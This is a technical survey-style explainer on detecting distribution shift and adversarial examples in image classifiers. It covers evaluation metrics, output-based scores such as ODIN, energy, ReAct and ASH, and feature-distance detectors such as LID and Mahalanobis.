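# Detecting distribution shift and adversarial attacks on image classifiers: the methods and what they cover

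## What the detectors are asked to do and how they are scored

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns the classes from labelled training images and works well on similar new images. Once in use, it also receives different images, such as objects not on the list, scenes in fog, or pictures somebody has altered to fool it, and it assigns those a class too. A detector is a second program that runs alongside the classifier and flags such images, so that a person can check them or the system can hold back from acting. Researchers built two families of detectors, mainly between 2017 and 2022. Distribution-shift detectors, which most papers call out-of-distribution detectors, look for images unlike the training data, and adversarial-attack detectors look for deliberate manipulation.

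An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training images. In practice, this means it belongs to one of the training classes and was photographed and collected in much the same way. An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution, either because its class is new or because it looks different from the training images.

### From pixels to an answer

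The image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the numbers in the inner layers, the features, serve as a description of the image. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

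$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest $p_i$, and people commonly read that number as the classifier's confidence.

This chain has no output for "none of these". The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so one of those classes always ranks highest. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and names a dish. It may also name the dish with high confidence, because the exponential function magnifies small differences. With two classes, a lead of 2 in the logits gives the leading class a probability of 88%, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. The probabilities depend only on the lead, so an image with weak scores for both classes can get the same probabilities as an image with strong scores for both.

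In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. The network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. The average was 92% for printed letters and 86% for real digits that the network got wrong. A probability of 91% is therefore little evidence by itself that the network has classified a digit correctly. But these probabilities were still usually lower than those for correctly classified digits, and a detector needs only that difference to separate the two groups.

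### Kinds of abnormal input

"Abnormal" covers images that have little in common with each other. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a benchmark called BROAD to test detectors on five kinds at once, with ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the normal data. Together with ordinary changes of scene or style, that makes six kinds:

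- New classes. The selfie sent to the food classifier is one.
- Changed appearance. A network trained on sunny street scenes receives foggy ones, with the same cars and pedestrians in them.
- Corruption, for example a photograph out of focus. BROAD contains blur, noise, snow and altered brightness, each at the strongest of five settings.
- Computer-generated images, such as a picture of a known class from the image generator Stable Diffusion.
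- Several known classes in one image. If a classifier separates dogs from cats, a photograph of a dog next to a cat has no single right answer. The BROAD team's more worrying case is a system that screens for dangerous objects and answers "hat" to an image of a hat and a knife.
- Adversarial examples. Someone changes the pixels of a dog photograph slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer.

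Most papers sort these under two headings. Semantic shift means that the image shows a class absent from training. Covariate shift means that the classes are known but the images look different, for example because of fog, noise or another camera. For an image $x$ and its label $y$, covariate shift changes the distribution $P(x)$ but leaves $P(y \mid x)$ unchanged, since a dog in fog is still a dog. Adversarial examples fall under covariate shift by this definition, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists them there with changes of background and sensor. In *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues do the same, but note that malicious intent sets them apart and that they lie closest to the training data because the change is nearly invisible. The image of the dog next to the cat fits neither heading well.

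*Generalized ODIN* (2020) tests semantic and covariate shift separately and together. It uses DomainNet, a dataset with the same classes in several styles, and divides the classes into halves A and B. The normal data are photographs of the A classes. Photographs of the B classes have only a semantic shift, sketches of the A classes have only a covariate shift, and sketches of the B classes have both.

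Real collections rarely divide so cleanly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a cat. The cat belongs to a new class, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unusual animal and "dog" is the closest to a correct answer. They also found classes that human labellers could not tell apart by eye, such as violin and viola, so an image filed under a new class may really show an old one. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) concludes that what counts as a class and what counts as a change of appearance depends entirely on the application. That seems right, and it means that a detector's benchmark score depends partly on where somebody decided to draw the class boundaries.

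How closely an OOD image resembles the training classes also matters. For a classifier of dog breeds, an image of a wolf is near-OOD because wolves look like dogs, and an image of a teapot is far-OOD.

### What "distribution shift detection" means

Papers use "distribution shift detection" (DSD) in more than one sense. *Distribution Shift Detection in Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Systems*, by Christidis, Charalampakis and colleagues, uses it only for changes in appearance. In this usage, training on sunny images and testing on foggy ones calls for DSD, while training on people and testing on animals calls for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a separate problem. The narrower sense suits the paper's subject, estimating distances from a single camera image, because a network that does this has no list of classes to which a new one could be added.

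In BROAD, distribution shift detection (DSD) means flagging any shifted input, whether or not the classifier gets it right. BROAD contrasts this with error detection, which means deciding whether the classifier's answer is wrong. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses the term for monitoring a stream of images for a change in its distribution. In the wide sense, which covers both uses, DSD means deciding whether inputs come from a distribution other than the training one, whether or not the classifier errs on them.

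BROAD's results show how much the set of shifted images can differ from the set of misclassified ones. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 74.2% of the clean images correctly, and its accuracy fell only to 68.0% on one set of attack images that the BROAD team had computed against a different network. For DSD, all the attack images are abnormal and the detector should flag them. Error detection counts only those whose classification changed from right to wrong, and the detector has to distinguish them from their unaltered originals. ResNet-50 also misclassified about a quarter of the clean images, and a perfect shift detector would miss all of those errors because the images had not shifted.

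Researchers disagree about which task matters more, detecting shifted inputs or detecting the classifier's errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed both in 2016, as "two related problems". Much of the later OOD work concentrated on new classes, where any answer is wrong and so the two tasks coincide. The case is less clear when only the appearance changes, because a good classifier should arguably just recognise the dog in the fog. For this reason, Yang and colleagues call detecting covariate shift controversial in their survey, and accept it mainly where the model ought to be very conservative, as with medical images. Guille-Escuret and colleagues reply that flagging an input may be easier than classifying it correctly, and that an operator may want to know about synthetic images or failed attacks even when the classifier handles them. Both positions are reasonable for different systems. A hospital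 that has just changed its scanner may very much want to know when its images look different, while a photo album has little use for a warning about fog.

### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score $a(x)$ for each image and flags the image if $a(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. OOD papers often use the opposite convention, in which a higher score means a more normal image; multiplying by $-1$ converts between the two. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they work with an already trained classifier without retraining it or changing its predictions.

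A lower threshold catches more abnormal images and raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of abnormal images that a detector flags against the share of normal images that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher abnormality score than a random normal one. Suppose three normal images have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two abnormal ones have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The abnormal image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector that scores every abnormal image above every normal one gets 100%.

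The other common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a single threshold. The two literatures differ in which images they count as positives. OOD papers usually treat normal images as the positives and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. FPR95 is then the share of abnormal images that also pass. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) instead treats the altered images as the positives. Under that convention, FPR95 would be the share of clean images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the attacks. Switching conventions leaves AUROC unchanged but generally changes FPR95, so an FPR95 figure can't be interpreted without knowing which group is positive.

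A detector can score well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as the abnormal images. A detector that relied on the largest softmax probability had an AUROC of nearly 90%. With the threshold set so that 95% of the normal images passed, it caught only 32% of the house numbers, so its FPR95 was about 68%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would choose because they would produce too many false alarms. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten early detectors, set a stricter standard, asking researchers to report at least the share of attacks that a detector catches at 1% false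 alarms.

### When abnormal images are rare

Neither measure depends on how common abnormal images are, and in use this can decide whether a detector is worth having. Suppose that 1,000,000 images arrive and 1,000 of them are abnormal. A detector catches 95% of the abnormal ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the normal ones. (If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of 99%.) The detector raises 950 true alarms. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 999,000 images, which makes 49,950. The share of alarms that are real is

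$$\frac{950}{950 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.9\%,$$

and whoever checks the alarms opens more than fifty ordinary pictures for every abnormal one. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 1%, while still catching 950, raises the share of real alarms to about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate must fall below 0.1%. Accuracy doesn't help here either, since a detector that never raises an alarm is right on 99.9% of these images.

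Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the AUROC is not ideal when one group is far larger than the other, and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of abnormal images caught. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on how rare abnormal images are, so a test set in which a third or half of the images are abnormal will give a flattering value if only one in a thousand is abnormal in deployment.

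### Images altered on purpose

Fog and new classes turn up without regard to the detector. An attacker can choose the image with the detector in mind. The standard definition of an adversarial example starts from an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ gets right and adds a change $\delta$:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. BROAD allows an $L_\infty$ change of 0.05, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

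Three attacks recur throughout the literature, and Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, review them among others:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step: it moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the classifier's error.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of that kind from a random starting point and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever it strays out.
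- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong answer, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty computed from the logits.

For the first two attacks, researchers limit how much the image can change and measure how often the attack succeeds. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, which aims to succeed, they measure how large a change it needed. This second measure is useful because a detector that doesn't stop any attacks outright may still force attackers to make larger changes.

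What the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. Following earlier work on computer security, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- Zero knowledge. The attacker knows the classifier and is unaware that there is a detector.
- Limited knowledge. The attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its builders trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. A common way round this is to train a substitute and hope that images which fool the substitute also fool the original.
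- Perfect knowledge. The attacker has the detector with all its parameters and can search for images that fool the classifier and pass the detector together.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to get past all ten detectors they studied. A zero-knowledge attack, which is designed without knowledge of the detector, is the easiest test for a detector.

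Papers also describe attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they define "white-box" differently. Aldahdooh and colleagues use it for an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, and treat knowledge of the detector separately. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, use it for full knowledge of both the classifier and any defence on top of it. A detector that "withstands white-box attacks" in the first sense may never have been tested against an attacker who knew it was there. Miller and colleagues consider full knowledge of the classifier plausible and full knowledge of the detector less so. That may hold for a company with a private detector, but it is a weak basis for trusting a published method, because anyone can read how it works.

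An attacker can target the detector itself. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that a small change can make an OOD image pass as normal or make a normal image trigger an alarm. Neither attack requires changing how the classifier labels a normal image.

### Two literatures

Both lines of work trace back in part to Hendrycks and Gimpel. In August 2016 they released *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, which presented three ways to detect an altered image. In October they released the baseline paper on detecting misclassified and OOD examples. One of the three adversarial detectors used the same softmax probabilities as the OOD baseline, but a footnote in the October paper refers readers interested in adversarial detection to the August paper, and later researchers kept the two problems separate.

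Defences meant to make classifiers answer correctly under attack had mostly failed, so researchers turned to detecting adversarial images instead. By November 2017 Carlini and Wagner could collect ten detectors from seven papers, all about a year old or less. The term "OOD detection" came into use the same year, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. OOD benchmarks use pairs of datasets. The classifier is trained on one, and the detector is tested on whether it can pick out images from the other. An adversarial benchmark can use a single dataset, with the same images before and after an attack. Because the benchmarks differed, researchers in the two areas could work for years without running each other's tests.

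Lee and colleagues noted in 2018 that most earlier methods had been evaluated on OOD samples or adversarial ones "but not both", and they tested their own method on each. Few others did the same. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers commonly prefer robustness to detection whenever the classes are known, since they would rather have the classifier find the right answer if one exists. This preference may also explain why detector builders paid so little attention to changes in appearance. In 2021, *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* reported no known study that had tried to detect a change of domain in image classification, although many papers had adapted classifiers to a new domain that the researchers had identified beforehand. In 2024, Karunanayake and colleagues still found that most research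 on OOD inputs and on adversarial ones was done "in silos".

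## Scores read from the classifier's output

A trained classifier's outputs tend to differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, so the simplest detectors apply a threshold to them. These detectors need one network and usually one pass through it, while dropout and ensemble methods compare several predictions for the same image. As in the OOD papers, a higher score $s(x)$ below means a more normal image, and FPR95 is the share of abnormal images that pass.

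### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest softmax probability as the score:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i$$

The detector flags an image if its maximum class probability falls below the threshold. Training raises the probability of the correct class on the training images. When an image resembles none of the classes, the classifier usually gives more of the probability to classes other than the top one. In the 2016 experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of scenes an average maximum probability of 72%. The score separated them from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 95%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the AUROC was 91%.

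The same score can also be used to detect misclassified images, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. On MNIST the AUROC was 97%, but the network misclassified only 1.7% of the digits, and with so few errors the AUPR was just 48%.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score but added two steps before reading it. Their detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

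$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then changes the image slightly, in the direction that makes the predicted class $\hat y$ more probable:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

Finally, ODIN runs $\tilde x$ through the network and compares the largest $S_i(\tilde x;T)$ with the threshold. It therefore needs a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass to compute the score.

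A numerical example shows what the temperature does. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat, and 0 for both car and truck, while an OOD image has 6 for dog and 1 for each of the others. At $T=1$ the dog photograph gets a maximum probability of 88% and the OOD image gets 98%, because the cat competes with the dog. At $T=1000$ all the probabilities are close to a quarter, but the order has reversed, with 25.11% for the dog photograph and 25.09% for the OOD image. For large $T$,

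$$\max_i S_i(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{KT}\sum_i (z_{\max} - z_i)\Big),$$

so the score ranks images by the summed lead of the top class over all the others, which is 18 for the dog photograph and 15 for the OOD image. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. The logits of a dog photograph were high for dog and cat and much lower for car and truck, whereas the logits below the top one lay closer together for OOD images.

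The change to the image applies the fast gradient sign method in reverse, raising the network's confidence instead of lowering it. To first order, the change increases $\log S_{\hat y}$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Normal images tended to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same softmax score, so the same small step raised their scores more.

ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with patches of ImageNet photographs as the abnormal images. Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which an operator could not do without knowing what abnormal images to expect. The gain also depended on how much the abnormal images differed from the training images. When they trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as new classes, FPR95 fell only from 84.1%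 to 81.1%.

### Maximum logit and energy

The softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so it loses their overall level. An image with logits $(5, 1, 0)$ and another with $(2, -2, -3)$ both have a maximum softmax probability of about 0.976, because the top logit exceeds the other two by 4 and 5 in each case. Temperature scaling can't separate the images either, because it divides these differences by the same constant for both.

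The simplest remedy is to skip the softmax and use the maximum logit, $s(x) = \max_i z_i$, which is 5 for the first image and 2 for the second. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for large sets of classes such as ImageNet-1K's, where many classes look alike and the softmax spreads probability among them. An ordinary photograph can then get a low maximum probability just because its exact class is hard to determine, though its largest logit may still be high.

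Using the maximum logit instead of the softmax score made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the average AUROC was 90.22% against 90.08% for the softmax score. For a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that rise came from artificial images. The AUROC went from 72% to 98% on computer-drawn blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of 69 new scene categories. The maximum logit also works for networks that may assign several labels to one image and have no softmax output. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 90% for such networks on two standard datasets.

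Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits together:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The energy, a term from physics, is the negative of this sum, so abnormal images should have high energy. For the two example images, $s_{\text{energy}}$ is about 5.02 and 2.02. It always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$, and when one class dominates, as here, the two scores nearly coincide. The link to the softmax score is

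$$\log \max_i p_i = z_{\max} - \log\sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for normal images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference that a detector could use. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their $s_{\text{energy}}$ scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images, so that energy tracks how likely an image is under the training distribution. This argument has a gap, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. A network that gave a training image the logits $(2, -2, -3)$ would have exactly the same loss on it as one that gave $(5, 1, 0)$. Since the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, whether familiar images get larger ones has to be tested by experiment.

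With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose by only about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two datasets, one of close-up photographs of textures and one of house numbers. On those two, the energy score was better at the threshold that passes 95% of normal images but worse over all thresholds together.

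### Clipping and pruning before the score

The next methods keep the score's formula but change the calculation that leads to it. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, $z_c = \sum_i w_{ic} h_i + b_c$, so a few extreme features or many small irrelevant ones can distort the logit.

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) clips large feature values before computing the energy score. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the features just before the last layer all had nearly the same average value on normal images. On OOD images, the averages varied widely and some features had sharp peaks, which can produce large logits and a confident answer. ReAct replaces each feature $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, c)$, where $c$ is the value that 90% of the features on normal images stay below, so the clipping removes more from OOD images than from normal ones.

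The peaks may come partly from batch normalisation, a step that rescales each value using the mean and variance of the training images. These statistics don't fit images from another distribution. When Sun and colleagues recomputed them on a batch of OOD images, the peaks disappeared. But networks with other kinds of normalisation also had irregular features on OOD images, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

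The ImageNet tests used four sets of abnormal images: photographs of species, two collections of scenes, and textures. ReAct lowered the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43%. The choice of limit matters, because clipping at the 65th percentile instead of the 90th raised FPR95 to 74.62%, which is worse than without clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered the classifier's accuracy by about one point, but an operator can avoid this loss by classifying with the original features and using the clipped ones only for the detector.

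Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, removed weights instead. DICE measures how much each feature contributes to each class on average over the training images,

$$v_{ic} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,w_{ic}\, h_i(x)\,],$$

keeps the weights with the largest contributions, and sets the others to zero before computing the energy score. A known class depends on a fairly small group of features. An OOD image also activates many of the others, each of which adds some noise to the logit, and without the corresponding weights that noise can't reach it. On CIFAR-100, DICE lowered the average FPR95 from 68.45% to 49.72%, while ReAct reached 62.27%. On ImageNet, ReAct did better, and the combination of the two did better than either.

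ASH, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, needs no statistics from the training data. For each image it sets the smallest features to zero, typically 60% to 90% of them, and then treats the rest in one of three ways:

- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the sum of the features stays what it was before pruning.
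- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ is the sum of the features before pruning and $s_2$ the sum after it.

Pruning alone (ASH-P) helped only modestly. Its average FPR95 on ImageNet was 50.32%, against 22.73% for ASH-B and 22.80% for ASH-S, which both add a second step. Djurisic and colleagues suggest that the method works because large networks compute far more detail than the task requires, but this would explain the pruning better than the second step, which brought most of the gain.

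ASH keeps the largest features while ReAct cuts them down, but the second step of ASH may reconcile the two. ASH-B flattens the peaks too, since it gives all surviving features the same value. ASH-S multiplies the surviving features by a smaller factor when a few peaks hold most of the total. The factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ if the surviving features make up half of the original sum, and $e^{1.25} \approx 3.5$ if they make up 80% of it. Sun and colleagues observed a few sharp peaks in the features of OOD images, so ASH-S would boost such images less.

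Djurisic and colleagues compared the methods on the four ImageNet test sets, taking most of the earlier figures from the ReAct paper:

| Score | What it edits | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | nothing | 66.95% | 81.99% |
| Energy | nothing | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| ODIN | temperature and image | 56.48% | 85.41% |
| DICE | weights | 34.75% | 90.77% |
| ReAct | large features | 31.43% | 92.95% |
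| DICE and ReAct | weights and large features | 27.25% | 93.40% |
| ASH-B | all features | 22.73% | 95.06% |

The ranking of the methods varies by network. On MobileNet, a smaller network for phones, DICE with ReAct had an average FPR95 of 31.64%, compared with 35.66% for ASH-B. None of the four sets covers changes such as fog, noise or a different camera. Sun and colleagues leave these out on purpose because they expect a classifier to cope with them.

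GradNorm reads a gradient instead of editing anything. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measured how far the softmax output is from equal probabilities for all classes, differentiated that measure with respect to the weights of the last layer, and added up the absolute values. The derivative for the weight $w_{ic}$ is $h_i(p_c - 1/K)$, so the sum splits into two factors:

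$$s_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_c \big|p_c - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big)$$

The score is high when the features are large and the prediction is far from uniform. An OOD image should have smaller features, a prediction closer to uniform, or both. Two images with identical softmax outputs can still get different scores if their features differ in size. Huang and colleagues reported that the score lowered FPR95 by up to 16.33 points. ViM, a later method, combines the logits with a distance computed from the features.

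### High confidence far from the training data

All these detectors assume that the output carries some sign that an image is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network it need not. A ReLU network sets negative values in its inner layers to zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. For almost every input $x$, multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$ drives the confidence to certainty:

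$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\; \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region the logits are linear functions of the input.
2. The points $\alpha x$ lie on a straight line from the origin. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line can't return to a region it has left, so beyond some $\alpha$ it stays in one region for good.
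3. In that region, every logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class pulls ahead, its lead grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to one.

The theorem needs one mild condition, that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, which ordinary training should almost always satisfy.

A higher temperature doesn't help, because if the logits are divided by 1,000, making $\alpha$ 1,000 times larger restores the same lead. The maximum logit and the energy score also rise along the line, provided the leading logit is increasing. ReAct is a partial exception because it clips features at $c$, which keeps the logits bounded, but the resulting confidence isn't guaranteed to be low. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs, and that only a different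 architecture could remove the problem. Networks built from radial basis functions, which respond to the distance from the training examples, do have low confidence far from those examples.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so real images can't be scaled up forever and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They tested what happens in practice by scaling up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipping the pixel values to the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. It was less confident on ordinary OOD images, averaging 80% on house numbers against 95% on CIFAR-10 images. The softmax score told these two sets apart with an AUROC of 85%, which suggests that the scores remain useful on images that nobody has chosen to defeat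 them, although the theorem rules out a guarantee.

An adversarial example can defeat these scores while staying close to a real photograph. Projected gradient descent can continue after the classifier's answer has changed, and each further step makes the wrong class more probable. The detector treats a high probability for any class as the sign of a normal image, so the attack passes the threshold even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists.

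Hein and colleagues tested confidence scores on CIFAR-10 against 80 steps of projected gradient descent with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The classifier's average confidence on the attacked images was 100% to three digits. The AUROC was 3.4%, far below chance, which means that in nearly all pairs of a clean and an attacked image, the classifier was more confident on the attacked one. Flagging very confident images instead would be a weak defence, because the attacker can stop at any confidence that is common among clean images. A threshold that flags low-confidence images does catch attacks that stop as soon as the answer changes, because the top two classes are then almost tied and neither can have much more than half of the probability.

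The maximum logit and the energy score can still flag an attack that produces a confident wrong prediction if the attack works mainly by lowering the other logits, as in the step from an uncertain output to $(2, -2, -3)$. If the attack instead raises the logit of the wrong class, both scores rise too, which makes the attack harder to flag.

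## Distances measured in the network's features

A confident wrong answer passes any threshold on the classifier's output, but the features that produced it may still be unusual. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, and very different features can produce the same sums. Distance-based detectors therefore compare an image's features with those of the training images. They store either the training features themselves or statistics such as their averages and ranges. They use the distance as the abnormality score $a(x)$, so a higher value means a more abnormal image.

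### Density and dimension around an image

An attack changes the classifier's answer without changing what the image shows. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that the altered image should therefore lie away from real images of the class it now imitates. If the classifier calls a dog photograph a cat, their detector compares it with the training images of cats. It computes a kernel density,

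$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} e^{-\|h(x)-h(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2},$$

and flags the image if the density is low. Here $h(x)$ is the vector of features in the last hidden layer, and $X_t$ is the set of training images of the predicted class $t$. The detector has to store that layer's features for every training image, sorted by class.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. An image at distance $\sigma$ contributes 37% of the maximum, and one at $2\sigma$ contributes 2%. If $\sigma$ is too small, the density drops to zero in the gaps between training images, and if it is too large, everything looks equally dense. The best value varies a lot by dataset. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 3.79 for MNIST.

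The density detects attacks better when they continue after the classifier's answer has changed. Ma and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small gradient steps. The AUROC was 68% when the attack stopped as soon as the answer changed and 99% when it ran for a fixed 50 steps. The softmax score, by contrast, misses the attacks that keep going. The likely reason for the difference is that extra steps keep raising the logit of the wrong class while moving the features beyond the region where real images of that class lie. Feinman and colleagues combined the density with a measure of how much the predictions vary under dropout, and reached an AUROC of 86% over all their attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner soon made the density much less effective by including it in the attack's objective.

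Ma and colleagues looked instead at how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it quadruples the number, and in $m$ dimensions it multiplies the number by $2^m$. The growth rate therefore gives an estimate of the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID):

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)},$$

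where $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour. If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5, because nearly all of them are close to the outer edge, as they would be in a ball of many dimensions.

Normal images occupy a low-dimensional part of the feature space. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push the image slightly off that part, to a place where its neighbours belong to several classes and spread in many directions. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a normal point and an adversarial point have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

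The LID detector uses every layer, from the input to the softmax, and measures distances to a random batch of only 100 training images, so it needs little storage. A logistic regression then combines the estimates by multiplying each by a learned weight and turning the sum into a probability. Ma and colleagues trained it on normal, attacked and randomly noisy images. They included the noisy images so that it wouldn't learn to flag every altered image. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 82% to 99.8% over five attacks, and was higher than the density's on each. A version trained only on a one-step attack still reached 93% against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

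### The Mahalanobis detector

In 2018 Lee and colleagues claimed that a single method could detect both OOD images and attacks. Their detector summarises each class by the average of its feature vectors, $\mu_c$, and describes the spread around these averages with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The abnormality score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$a_{\text{M}}(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

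The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the training images vary in it. Suppose a class has mean $(0,0)$ and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is $2^2/4 = 1$ for the first and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ for the second. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, and the second is four away, which is very rare.

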